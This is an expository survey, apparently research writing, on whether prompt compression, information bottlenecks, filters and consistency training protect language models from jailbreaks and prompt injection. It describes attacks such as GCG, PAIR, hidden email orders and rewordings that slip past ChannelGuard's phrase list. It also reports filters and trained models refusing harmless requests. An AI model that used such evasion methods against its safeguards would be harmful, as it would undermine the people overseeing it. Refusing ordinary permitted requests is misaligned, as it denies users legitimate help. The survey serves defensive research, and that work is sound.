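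In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues measured this tradeoff on handwritten digits. One classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep the correct label for 87% of test images if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits within that limit until people read them as different digits. The classifier often kept the old label, as its guarantee required. It agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and on 12% of those altered by hand. Random guessing among ten digits would score about the same as the 12%.

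Tramèr and colleagues also prove that there is no easy way to choose the right amount of invariance. A distance measure that always placed images with the same meaning closer together than images with different meanings would be enough to classify every image correctly. The same seems to apply to text. A compressor that merged all true paraphrases and nothing else would already have to capture the text's meaning perfectly, which would leave little for the model it protects to do.

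Compression is more likely to drop an exception if it is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 requests under the refund policy involves a gift card, which needs a manager's approval. Dropping that exception lowers *I*(*Z*;*Y*) by only about 0.011 bits. Storing it takes equally few bits, so keeping it still improves the exact objective for any *β* above 1. But real training only approximates the objective and can easily miss such a small gain.

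Finally, an attack whose meaning matters to the task will survive compression. An accurate summary of the email would mention the hidden order to forward the inbox, so the order counts as relevant information. The objective has no variable for who wrote the text or what authority they have. A developer could add training emails that contain hostile orders, paired with answers that ignore them, so that training favors discarding such orders at the bottleneck. But the protection would come mainly from those examples, which can also be used to train a model without a bottleneck.

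### Fewer tokens need not mean less information

The argument so far assumes that a smaller representation carries less information, which is often false for soft compression, as the size of a gist token's cache suggested. A 26-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 26 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 389 bits, while even a single input vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can nominally hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, enough for 168 such prompts.

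A model can use only part of the nominal capacity, because most patterns of 65,536 bits would be meaningless to it. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues measured the usable part in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025). They kept a language model fixed, placed one adjustable vector in front of a text, and tuned the vector until the model could reproduce the text from it. Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens of a novel from a single vector with 99% accuracy.

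The model can guess part of a novel without help, so Kuratov and colleagues also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. For novels, the average reduction was 4,866 bits, or about 7% of nominal capacity. For random words, it was 4,541 bits, even though the longest recoverable text was only half as long. Whether a text fits in the vector depends on how much information it contains, and only indirectly on its length.

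Even this usable capacity is more than 12 times what the 26-token prompt can carry. Compressors that produce a vector in one pass do much worse than this slow tuning. Kuratov and colleagues put the limit for such compressors at about tenfold compression if the text must be fully recoverable. This explains how gist tokens can lose the end of a long identifier despite having ample space. But an attacker's text can be short enough to fit easily. An order to forward the inbox takes perhaps 15 tokens, or at most about 225 bits.

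A standard language model doesn't merge paraphrases by default either. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at their last token in a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models. Two prompts can share a state only if the model's parameters satisfy an exact equation, and random initialisation followed by ordinary training has probability zero of producing such parameters. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two prompts that shared a state. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the internal states at all its positions.

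The proof assumes smooth activation functions and exact real numbers. If numbers are rounded coarsely, different inputs can produce the same internal state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats this caveat about limited precision and extends the result from internal states to the model's output probabilities.

The theorem appears to cover a single gist token too, since the token's final state is the last state of a prompt that ends with it. If so, two phrasings of "Summarise this email" produce different gist vectors, and strictly speaking *I*(*Z*;*X*) is as large as it would be without compression. The model can still learn in training to respond the same way to both vectors, which is a useful invariance, but an attacker can look for wordings to which it doesn't extend.

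Weingarten and colleagues describe a related objection that Amjad and Geiger raised in 2020. In a network without randomness, *I*(*X*;*Z*) is infinite for continuous inputs. For discrete inputs such as text, it stays constant under most small changes to the network, so training can't reduce it gradually. The noise in the variational version avoids both problems. Gisting has neither this noise nor a penalty on information. It has only the prediction term and a short sequence, which limits information weakly.

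### Image classifiers and the 2021 re-evaluation

The first evidence that bottlenecks improve security came from image classifiers. An attacker changes an image's pixels slightly so that it looks the same to a person but the classifier labels it differently. A common method computes the gradient, which shows how each pixel should change to increase the classifier's error, and adjusts the pixels accordingly in one step or many.

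Alemi and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. With about 45 bits of information per image, their classifier was right 80.12% of the time, compared with 78.75% for a similar network without the bottleneck. With the compression weight set to zero, the classifier retained more than 10,000 bits per image and was slightly less accurate. For this task, at least, nearly all of those bits were unnecessary.

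They then tried to get 30 correctly classified photographs labeled "soccer ball". The attack always succeeded against networks without the bottleneck, but only 17 times out of 30 against the network with it, and the changes to the images had to be nearly seven times as large. In the other 13 cases, the network still gave the image a wrong label, just not the one the attacker wanted. The bottleneck would therefore make it harder for an attacker to cause a particular action, but an attacker who only needs a filter to make a mistake would still succeed every time.

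In 2020, Fischer and Alemi reported stronger results. They found that a refined version of the bottleneck could resist attacks better than adversarial training, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Korshunova, Stutz, Alemi and colleagues (2021) tested such claims with stronger attacks in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*.

In one test on handwritten digits, the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to turn every image solid grey. No classifier should then exceed 10% accuracy, the rate for guessing among ten digits. The bottleneck models did, so the attack was evidently failing to find changes that must exist. When Korshunova and colleagues switched to a 40-step attack with a smaller limit of 0.2 and restarted it from many random points, accuracy fell to zero as the number of restarts rose.

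The explanation is that the bottleneck had made the gradients misleading. A gradient attack uses the local slope of the model's error to decide how to change an input. Around many images, the bottleneck models' error was nearly flat, with steep areas elsewhere, so the slope gave little guidance. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation. It makes a model look robust against gradient attacks, but other search methods can still find the harmful inputs.

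The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, were similar. A standard attack was so unreliable that some networks with no defence outscored a well-known adversarially trained model. Under a combination of stronger attacks, the undefended networks' accuracy fell to zero. The bottleneck networks' accuracy varied widely with the random seed used in training, and the best of them scored 15.8%, compared with above 90% on unaltered images. Korshunova and colleagues concluded that bottlenecks alone are not a strong defence, and that their experiments were inconclusive on whether bottlenecks are any better than no defence.

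Korshunova and colleagues also built a toy problem in which a bottleneck should help. Each example has two features. The sign of the first always gives the correct label, and its value ranges up to 10 in either direction, so an attacker usually needs a large change to flip it. The sign of the second gives the correct label 90% of the time, but its value never exceeds 1 in either direction. An ideal bottleneck would keep only one bit, the sign of the first feature. But the trained network also relied on the second feature, and changing that feature by 1 was enough to fool it. They could not say whether the cause was the training procedure, the approximate objective or something else. The problem arises partly because the objective never penalises errors on altered inputs, so the network can put its decision boundaries close to real examples.

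Some later papers still treat the link between compression and robustness as established. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) states that a lower bottleneck loss indicates a more robust model. Weingarten and colleagues report substantial gains from their tighter version of the objective. Their image tests used the single-step gradient attack that had overstated robustness in the earlier work and, on 1% of the images, a stronger optimisation attack.

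### Text classifiers

A sender can't change a word by a tiny amount, so attacks on text classifiers replace words with synonyms or misspell them. These are simple paraphrase attacks, so the results are more relevant to prompts.

InfoBERT (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) applies the bottleneck to the vectors for individual words in the language models BERT and RoBERTa. A second training term ties the representation of the whole sentence to words that are useful but hard to attack. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much an attack can reduce performance. The limit gets lower as each word vector carries less information about its word, but it includes a constant that remains even when that information is zero. It also depends on the information in the attacked words, which training on ordinary text doesn't control.

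In one test, models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another after an attack program, TextFooler, had replaced words with near-synonyms. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 19.4% with ordinary training to 42.5% with InfoBERT. But the comparison is unfair to the ordinary model, because Wang and colleagues created the altered sentences by attacking ordinary RoBERTa, then reused them on InfoBERT. An ordinary BERT model with no defence scored 44.9% on the same sentences. Much of InfoBERT's apparent gain may therefore come from the attack having targeted a different model.

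On a separate set of examples that people had written to fool such models, the gain was smaller, from 33.2% to 36.2%. A third test is closer to prompt injection, because the model answers a question about a passage with a misleading sentence added. InfoBERT raised the score on this test from 72.9 to 78.5, compared with 93.5 on unaltered passages. The bottleneck seems to have helped a little, but most of the drop in score remained.

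Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck*, ran a better test. They placed the bottleneck after BERT's last layer, where the vectors reflect whole sentences, and reduced the output to 100 or 200 numbers. They also attacked each model directly. The table gives accuracy on film-review sentences (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and full film reviews (IMDB), with TextFooler as the attack:

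| | SST-2 | AG News | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, no attack | 93.2% | 94.5% | 91.5% |
| Bottleneck, no attack | 93.3% | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Ordinary BERT, attacked | 25.3% | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| Best adversarial training, attacked | 34.6% | 59.0% | 48.2% |
| Bottleneck, attacked | 37.6% | 68.6% | 52.2% |
| Bottleneck and adversarial training, attacked | 40.4% | 70.8% | 64.3% |

This is the best evidence for the idea among the classifier studies. The bottleneck barely reduced accuracy, and it beat adversarial training on all three datasets under this attack. Under another attack, which uses BERT itself to suggest replacement words, adversarial training did slightly better than the bottleneck on AG News and IMDB.

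Misleading gradients can't directly explain the gains, because TextFooler doesn't use gradients. It deletes words one at a time, measures how the classifier's confidence changes, and replaces the words that matter most. The bottleneck could still hinder it by making those confidence scores less informative. The attack did need more attempts, averaging 2,078 per IMDB review instead of 611. Zhang and colleagues also limited the attacker to changing about 15% of the words and used existing attack programs, none designed for the bottleneck. An adaptive attack might do much better, as it did on images.

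It is also unclear how far these results extend to a general assistant. A film-review classifier has two possible answers, so the correct output contains at most one bit, and a bottleneck can discard almost everything else. A general assistant may have to translate, quote or count the words of whatever it receives, so almost any detail might matter to some request, and much less is safe to discard. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest for narrow components, such as a filter that decides whether to allow a request.

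### Compression can create sensitive directions

More recent work suggests that compression can make a network easier to attack. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) studied networks whose weights are easy to compress because a few neurons or directions account for most of their effect. The study concerns compressing the network rather than its prompt, but the mechanism may be relevant to both.

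A layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches some directions more than others. Suppose the squares of the stretching factors add up to 100. If 100 directions share this total equally, each has a factor of 1, and an attacker's change of size 0.1 still has size 0.1 after the layer. If only four directions share it equally, each has a factor of 5, and a change of size 0.1 along one of them grows to 0.5. A random change would rarely line up with those four directions, but an attacker can choose a change that does.

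For a layer with *h* neurons and weight matrix **W**, Barsbey and colleagues prove that the largest stretching factor is at most

[(1 − *ε*) / (1 − *s*)] × (√*h* / *k*) × ‖**W**‖,

where *k* is the number of dominant directions, *ε* is the share of the total that lies outside them, *s* measures how unequal they are, and ‖**W**‖ is the overall size of the weights. As *k* gets smaller, the limit rises. An upper limit shows only what is possible, so the experiments matter more. In a small network for handwritten digits, the authors made the weights more compressible while holding their overall size fixed. Accuracy under attack fell sharply, and the attacks lined up with the dominant directions. Compressibility also reduced robustness in larger image models, including a vision transformer and CLIP, which matches images with text. Adversarial training made the networks more robust overall but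 did not remove the effect. The more compressible networks were also more vulnerable to universal attacks, in which one fixed change works on many different inputs.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) study a case closer to a compressed prompt, because they narrow the representation itself. Barsbey co-wrote both papers, so they are not fully independent. When a network has to represent more concepts than its vector has dimensions, it gives them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. When the network reads one concept, it also picks up a little of every concept that overlaps with it.

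*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) describes how an attacker can combine these small overlaps. Suppose a target concept has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others. An attacker who raises each of the 50 by 0.1 raises the reading of the target by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5 without changing the target directly. In ordinary inputs, few concepts are active at once, so their combined effect tends to stay small, but an attacker can choose a combination that ordinary inputs never contain.

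Stevinson and colleagues tested this in a toy network that had to report which of several classes had the most evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When they held the number of dimensions fixed and added classes, accuracy under attack fell steadily. The direction of the attacks also closely matched the theory's prediction, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. In vision transformers, narrowing the layer before the output made the overlaps between classes a much better predictor of how an attack would change the image. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.16 with ten dimensions for the ten classes and 0.89 with two. These figures describe the structure of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed. Stevinson and colleagues note that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

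These findings are compatible with the information-bottleneck argument because a network can make a representation smaller in two ways. It can discard details, which leaves an attacker with less to change, or pack the same details more tightly, which creates overlaps that an attacker can exploit. Ordinary gist training doesn't penalise retaining information, so it doesn't particularly favour discarding details over packing them. A gist token also has to represent a whole instruction at once, so its vector probably has more active concepts than an ordinary token's. However, none of these experiments used compressed prompts, and an attacker who can only choose words has less precise control than one who can adjust every pixel.

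## Does compressing or filtering the prompt stop jailbreaks and reworded attacks?

A filter in front of a model has a much narrower job than the model itself, so it should be one of the better places for a bottleneck. *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first jailbreak defence built on this idea. The system, IBProtector, blanks out part of each prompt before the model receives it and leaves the model unchanged. The models it protected are now old, but the paper tests the theory directly on real prompts.

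### How IBProtector masks a prompt

A component called the extractor decides what to blank out. It consists of a small language model, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, and an added output layer. For each token *x*ₜ of the prompt, it produces a number *π*ₜ between 0 and 1, the probability of keeping that token. The system then draws a mask value *M*ₜ, which is 1 with probability *π*ₜ and 0 otherwise, and puts a full stop in place of every token with a 0. Writing *μ* for the full stop, the protected model receives

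*z*ₜ = *M*ₜ *x*ₜ + (1 − *M*ₜ) *μ*.

The masked prompt has as many tokens as the original, so IBProtector doesn't save any computation. It only reduces the information the model can get from the prompt.

Each training example pairs a prompt *x* with a desired response *y*, which is a refusal for a jailbreak and an answer for an ordinary question. Training adjusts the extractor to minimise

*L* = *L*_info + *α* (*L*_M + *λ* *L*_con), with *α* = 0.5 and *λ* = 1.

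The first term measures whether the masked prompt still leads to the desired response:

*L*_info = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *z*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) + Σₜ *D*ₖₗ( *f*(*z*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ *f*(*x*, *y*₍<ₜ₎) ).

The first half of the loss penalises masks that make the desired response unlikely. The second half keeps the model's predictions close to those it makes with the full prompt, to stop the extractor from finding strange masks that happen to trigger the right words. For a jailbreak, the two halves partly conflict, because the full prompt makes the model likely to comply while the desired response is a refusal.

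The next term is the compression penalty:

*L*_M = Σₜ [ *π*ₜ log(*π*ₜ / *r*) + (1 − *π*ₜ) log((1 − *π*ₜ) / (1 − *r*)) ], with *r* = 0.5.

This term is zero when the extractor keeps every token with probability *r*, and it rises to one bit for each token the extractor is certain to keep or blank out. It therefore discourages certainty except where certainty helps produce the desired response. The last term, *L*_con, is the average size of the jump from *π*ₜ to *π*ₜ₊₁. It favours keeping whole phrases over scattered words.

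This bottleneck is loose because *L*_M limits how much the mask depends on the prompt, not how much of the prompt gets through. An extractor that decided whether to keep each token by tossing a fair coin would incur no penalty and still pass about half the words. In practice, even more of the meaning seems to survive. By two standard similarity measures, IBProtector's masked prompts were about as close to the originals as prompts with a random 10% of their content masked.

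The extractor is also designed to let the harmful request through, because the protected model has to recognise the request to refuse it. The extractor therefore learns to keep the request and remove the text that disguises it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the defence then depends on the model's own refusal training, and that a better-trained model should benefit more.

### Results on fixed attacks

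Liu and colleagues took 520 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench and disguised them with two attack programs. GCG uses gradients to find a string of odd characters that makes the model comply when added to the request. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request as fluent prose, often a role-play, and revise it after each refusal. The extractor trained on 400 prompts from each program and 400 trivia questions. The test used another 120 prompts from each program, and gave these attack success rates:

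| Defence | PAIR, Vicuna-13B | PAIR, Llama-2-7B | GCG, Vicuna-13B | GCG, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% | 27.5% |
| SmoothLLM (random character changes) | 68.3% | 43.3% | 24.2% | 4.2% |
| Fine-tuning the model on the same data | 62.5% | 47.5% | 32.5% | 12.5% |
| Semantic Smooth (summarising the prompt) | 20.0% | 40.8% | 1.7% | 10.0% |
| IBProtector | 19.2% | 16.7% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

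Even SmoothLLM's random character changes stop most of the odd strings, though Liu and colleagues ran it with a single altered copy of each prompt instead of its usual vote over several. PAIR's attacks are harder to stop because they rely on meaning, which remains when a few words are removed.

The fine-tuning row is the most useful comparison for the theory because it tests whether the protection comes only from the training examples. Training the model directly on those examples worked much worse than IBProtector, so the mask does seem to add something. The evidence that IBProtector beats summarising is weaker, at least on Vicuna, where it stopped only one more PAIR attack out of 120 than summarising did.

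IBProtector also worked against prompts from three attack programs that were absent from its training data. The attacks' success rate fell from 88.6% to 18.9% on Vicuna and from 29.0% to 0.7% on Llama-2. The success rate of one cipher attack on GPT-4 fell from 56% to 24%, but this test is less informative because Liu and colleagues masked the request before encoding it, whereas in real use the filter would receive the ciphertext.

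The share of 230 harmless trivia questions that the models answered fell slightly, from 97.8% to 96.5% for Vicuna and from 98.7% to 97.0% for Llama-2. This measure counts any reply without a refusal phrase as an answer, so it wouldn't detect wrong answers caused by a missing word. The trivia questions also don't resemble jailbreaks.

Some of the protection probably comes from making prompts hard to understand. When Liu and colleagues filled the gaps with random tokens instead of full stops, PAIR's success rate fell to 2.5% on Vicuna and 1.7% on Llama-2, but Llama-2 then answered only 67.4% of the trivia questions. It is also hard to count one of their examples of a PAIR attack on Llama-2 as a prevented jailbreak, because the prompt asks about making online content easy to find and nothing in its wording is harmful. The model gave ordinary marketing advice without the filter, but with it replied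 that the question was unclear and might be harmful.

### When the attacker can try again

All of these prompts came from attacks on the undefended models. Liu and colleagues also ran PAIR against the defended models, so that it could revise each prompt in response to what got through. It had up to 20 rounds for each of 50 requests, with three variants per round:

| Defence | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B |
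|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 52% |
| SmoothLLM | 96% | 52% |
| Semantic Smooth | 86% | 44% |
| IBProtector | 52% | 36% |

IBProtector did best again. It slowed attacks on Vicuna, raising the average number of rounds from 6.1 to 15.6, but about half the requests still succeeded, compared with 19.2% in the fixed test. Semantic Smooth's results on Vicuna worsened even more. It looked as good as IBProtector against old prompts but was nearly useless once PAIR could respond to it. The two tests used different numbers of requests and attempts, so the exact gaps mean little, but a developer relying on the fixed test would have ranked the two defences as equal.

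This was also a mild adaptive attack, because PAIR adjusts its prompts using only the model's replies, without information about the mask, the extractor or the training data. Other defences have the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 review of published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, found that most failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### SecurityLingua adds a warning

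In *SecurityLingua*, Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a compressor to find the real request in a prompt. The compressor builds on LLMLingua-2, the hard compressor that labels each word "keep" or "discard". LLMLingua-2 is designed to preserve the content of a text, so it also keeps much of the story around a disguised request. SecurityLingua's compressor learns to keep only the request. Given a long role-play set in a detective novel, for example, it keeps the clause containing the request for a plan to sell illegal goods online.

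The training data consists of about 221,000 prompts, each with a short version that states its intention. A little over half are harmless. For long prompts, Li and colleagues asked a language model to cut everything except the intention. For short requests, they asked for a longer version with added context. GPT-4o refused to process more than 73.7% of the malicious prompts, so they passed these to Mistral-Large and the few remaining ones to a Llama model without safety training.

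A matching program then labelled each word of the long prompt "keep" if it appeared in the short version. Li and colleagues discarded the examples whose short version differed most from the original wording. In use, the compressor keeps every word it gives a probability above 0.5.

SecurityLingua puts the extracted words into the system prompt, in a sentence that states what the user wants, and then sends the user's original message in full. With *s* for the system instructions, *x* for the message and *C* for the compressor, the model computes *f*(*s* ⊕ *C*(*x*) ⊕ *x*). A bottleneck would leave out the original message and compute *f*(*s* ⊕ *C*(*x*)). SecurityLingua therefore adds a warning to the prompt, but every word of the attack still reaches the model.

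Li and colleagues tested SecurityLingua as a warning against PAIR, GCG, a set of handwritten jailbreaks and an attack based on random search. It worked well, cutting the average success rate across Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 35% without a defence to 1%. The next best method, which checks many partly erased copies of the prompt, reached 4%. The random-search attack accounted for most of the undefended average, and SecurityLingua cut its success rate from 78–93% to 3–5%.

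SecurityLingua also had little effect on ordinary work. GPT-4's average score on four sets of exam questions rose from 69.7 to 72.0, mostly because of a seven-point gain in grade-school mathematics, and it refused none of the questions. With SmoothLLM, the average fell to 58.0. SecurityLingua added about 25 milliseconds and 32 tokens per request, while SmoothLLM added about 4,260 tokens and the erasing method about 9,000. SecurityLingua adds less because it runs a small classifier once instead of having a large model answer many variants.

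Sending the full message explains much of the good utility result. If the compressor drops an important word, the model can still read it in the original, which isn't possible with IBProtector. The more likely problem is refusing a harmless request that resembles a dangerous one, and exam questions don't test for that.

The 1% result comes from tests with general-purpose attacks, none of which exploits how SecurityLingua works. An attacker who knew about it would look for a prompt whose extracted intention sounds innocent. The compressor can only keep words that are in the prompt, so a request that is implied, encoded or spread over several harmless-looking sentences might leave little to extract. The warning could then make a harmful request look safe, and it would appear in the system prompt, which models are trained to prioritize over the user's message.

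### ChannelGuard and its three possible outputs

In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) moved the filtering inside a team of agents. One model plans, three workers answer parts of the question using tools and stored notes, and another model combines the answers. A gate checks the text at each handover. The information bottleneck inspired the design, but the gates are not trained with it.

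Each gate has a list of 20 typical attack phrases. A small model turns every sentence *s* of the incoming text *t* into a vector **e**(*s*), and does the same for each phrase *b* on the list *B*. The gate then finds the closest match:

risk(*t*) = max cos(**e**(*s*), **e**(*b*)), over all sentences *s* in *t* and all phrases *b* in *B*.

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If the risk is at least 0.60, the gate blocks the text. Between 0.42 and 0.60, it passes only the first two sentences. Below 0.42, it passes everything unchanged.

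In the main test, a prompt contained an order to print a harmless marker, and the attack succeeded if the marker appeared in the final answer. Each cell of the table is based on 30 questions:

| Attack and defence | GPT-5 | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard injection, undefended | 33% | 80% | 77% |
| Standard injection, ChannelGuard | 17% | 3% | 10% |
| Reworded injection, undefended | 67% | 63% | 57% |
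| Reworded injection, ChannelGuard | 67% | 60% | 57% |

The reduction for standard injections is large and statistically significant on the two open models. The smaller reduction on GPT-5, which ran behind Microsoft's own content filter, could be due to chance. Accuracy on 30 mathematics problems didn't change on any of the three models.

The reworded attacks are a simple adaptive test, because their writer knew the phrase list and avoided its vocabulary. Rewording alone removed nearly all the protection. Of the 30 reworded attacks, the gates blocked one on GPT-5, one on Qwen and none on Llama.

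An attacker can get past ChannelGuard's gate, even though it has only three possible outputs, because the gate forwards the whole text when its decision is "pass". The decision carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, which is less than the three bits of the eight-label message described earlier, but in that design the next component receives only the label. Hossain and colleagues note that their limit covers the decision and not the text that the gate forwards.

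Having few possible outputs also doesn't make the gate's decision correct. Suppose an order scores 0.70 against the closest phrase, and the attacker finds a version with the same meaning that scores 0.35. The gate blocks the first and passes the second in full. The attacker has to change only one decision and can try many wordings, while the list covers 20. A lower threshold would catch more of these versions but also more harmless text.

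The middle option is the only one that compresses. It keeps the first two sentences of a text, which removes an attack at the end but preserves one at the beginning. In the tests, attacks in tool results came at the end, and none succeeded after a gate shortened the result. Attacks in user prompts often came at the start. When the first gate shortened a prompt containing an attack, the run ended safely 77% of the time with GPT-5, 51% with Qwen and 41% with Llama. Attackers can choose where to put the attack, so they can avoid this protection by putting it in the first two sentences.

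Even the results for standard injections may overstate the protection. Three of the 20 phrases contain the test's own marker, and one of these was the closest match in nearly half of all blocks on the open models. Hossain and colleagues checked this by replacing the marker with random text in tool results and stored notes, and the gates still blocked 178 of 180 attacks on the open models. This suggests that the gates don't rely on the marker in those channels, but the check didn't cover injections in the user's prompt, which produced the headline reductions. ChannelGuard also blocked every attack hidden in a tool result on all five models, but without it, only two of 30 succeeded on Qwen and none did on the other four models. On GPT-5, Microsoft's filter stopped 24 of the 30, and the other six failed against the model itself.

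Two other filters did better on the reworded attacks. With a language model as the judge, no attacks succeeded on Qwen or Llama, but 43% did on GPT-5. With SmoothLLM, between 13% and 20% succeeded, but the share of ordinary questions answered correctly also fell, from 57% to 40% on GPT-5. Judging meaning probably works better than matching phrases. But the rewordings avoided ChannelGuard's list and weren't designed to fool the other two filters, so those filters weren't tested against attacks adapted to them. IBProtector gave almost no protection against the same prompts, but Hossain and colleagues don't describe how they set it up, so the result is weak evidence about the original system.

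### Training a model to respond alike to different wordings

A developer can also leave the prompt whole and train the model to ignore differences in wording. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, measured how much wording affected models of that time. They asked 36 graduate students to write new instructions for standard tasks and compared these with instructions from the models' training. The new instructions lowered average accuracy by 2.2 to 5.6 points on five models. In one experiment, a familiar instruction for the wrong task worked better than an unfamiliar one for the right task.

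To reduce this sensitivity, Sun and colleagues added a few learned vectors in front of the instruction, rather than replacing it as gist tokens do, and kept the model fixed. They trained the vectors on paraphrases written by GPT-4, penalising differences between the model's output probabilities for a reference instruction and for its paraphrase. On a varied set of reasoning tasks, accuracy with unseen wordings rose by 1.8 points for one model and 3.7 for another. Training the vectors on the same paraphrases without the penalty raised accuracy by 0.2 points or less.

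The stated aim was to bring the internal representations of equivalent instructions closer together. But the penalty compares outputs, and the representations moved only a little. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes work from 2024 that acts on the representations directly. That training pulls together the hidden states for paraphrases of one instruction and pushes apart those for the same instruction with different data. These projects deal with innocent rewording, where nobody is searching for a phrase that still causes trouble.

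Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied the idea to attacks and compared the two targets, outputs and internal states. They started with harmful requests that a model refused when they were plain but answered inside a jailbreak. In the output version, the model generates its own refusal of the plain request and then trains to give the same response to the disguised one. In the internal version, training minimises the average over layers *l* and shared tokens *t* of

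‖ *h*ₜ,ₗ(disguised) − *h*⁰ₜ,ₗ(plain) ‖²,

where *h* is the activation of the model in training and *h*⁰ is that of the original model. The comparison covers only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because matching every position made training unstable.

There was good reason to expect the internal version to work. In a preliminary test, a small model resisted a user's wrong suggestion on multiple-choice questions 49% of the time. When Irpan and colleagues overwrote its activations with those from the same question without the suggestion, it resisted 86% of the time. Training the model to produce such activations by itself achieved only 64%. On jailbreaks, the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash were:

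| Training | ClearHarm attacks that succeed | WildguardTest attacks that succeed | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Match internal states | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Match outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |

Matching outputs stopped far more attacks, but the model then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, because those prompts are deliberately written to resemble jailbreaks. Other training settings reduced these refusals but gave up some safety. The attacks came from a fixed collection that included some types absent from training, and no attacker adapted to the trained model.

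Irpan and colleagues also tracked a smaller model's internal states while it learned to match outputs, this time to resist a user's wrong suggestions. The states for the two versions of a prompt moved further apart, even as the answers became more alike. The bottleneck argument relies on a model merging different wordings into one internal representation, but this result shows that a model can learn to ignore wording without doing so.

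Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*. They added two more internal targets, one of which is the pattern of attention weights. Averaged over five open models, matching attention reduced jailbreaks the most, although its lead over matching activations was within the margin of error. Matching outputs entirely removed the effect of a different attack, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets it continue. The internal methods did clearly worse against this attack and received almost no useful training signal. The best target seems to depend on the attack, and a developer can't know in advance which attack someone will use.

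All these methods copy what the model already does with the plain request, so its response to that request has to be good to begin with. Irpan and colleagues removed examples in which the model answered the plain harmful request, because training on them would have made the model consistently unsafe. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) is mainly about this danger.

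## Does giving instructions their own encoder stop prompt injection?

An instruction encoder passes the trusted instruction to the main model as vectors or weight changes, so the model receives only the data as text. Someone who sends a malicious email can't write to the encoder, much as user input can't change a database query protected by a prepared statement. But the main model still processes the email, and its training determines whether it follows instructions in the text.

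### Turning an instruction into weights

Ivison, Bhagia and colleagues (2022), in *HINT*, built an instruction encoder to save computation. They started with T5, a language model with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the answer. To this they added a hypernetwork, a network that produces weights for another network. Given "Summarise this email", the system works as follows:

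1. T5's encoder turns the instruction into a series of vectors.
2. The hypernetwork uses attention to collect information from these vectors, with a separate learned query for each piece of the weights it has to produce.
3. Small networks turn the results into adapters, which are pairs of small matrices added to each layer, and prefixes, which are 30 extra key and value vectors for each layer's attention.
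4. The main model, with these parts inserted, encodes the email without the instruction.
5. The decoder writes the answer using both the encoded email and the encoded instruction from step 1.

For a vector **h**, an adapter changes a layer's output from FFN(**h**) to

FFN(**h**) + **W**₁ GELU(**W**₂**h**),

where FFN is the layer's existing feed-forward network and GELU is a fixed nonlinear function. **W**₂ reduces **h** to 512 numbers and **W**₁ expands the result to the original size. If **h** has 2,048 numbers, the two matrices contain about 2.1 million weights per layer. As with gist tokens, the instruction therefore moves into a form with far more raw space than its text needed.

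HINT saves computation by processing the instruction only once. For *n* inputs of *i* tokens each and an instruction of *t* tokens, an ordinary model processes *n*(*t* + *i*) tokens and HINT processes about *t* + *ni*. With a 2,000-token instruction and 100 emails of 300 tokens, that is 230,000 tokens compared with 32,000. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, HINT matched strong models that received the full instruction every time, with up to four times less computation.

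Other systems from the period also turned task descriptions into adapters. One, by Phang and colleagues (2022), removed the instruction from the main model's input and did much worse than ordinary prompting. Ivison and colleagues had the same problem until they also gave the decoder the encoded instruction (step 5), so the generated weights alone apparently lost too much information. These projects aimed to improve performance on new tasks or lower costs, and the findings that Ivison and colleagues highlight don't concern attacks.

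### The email keeps its authority

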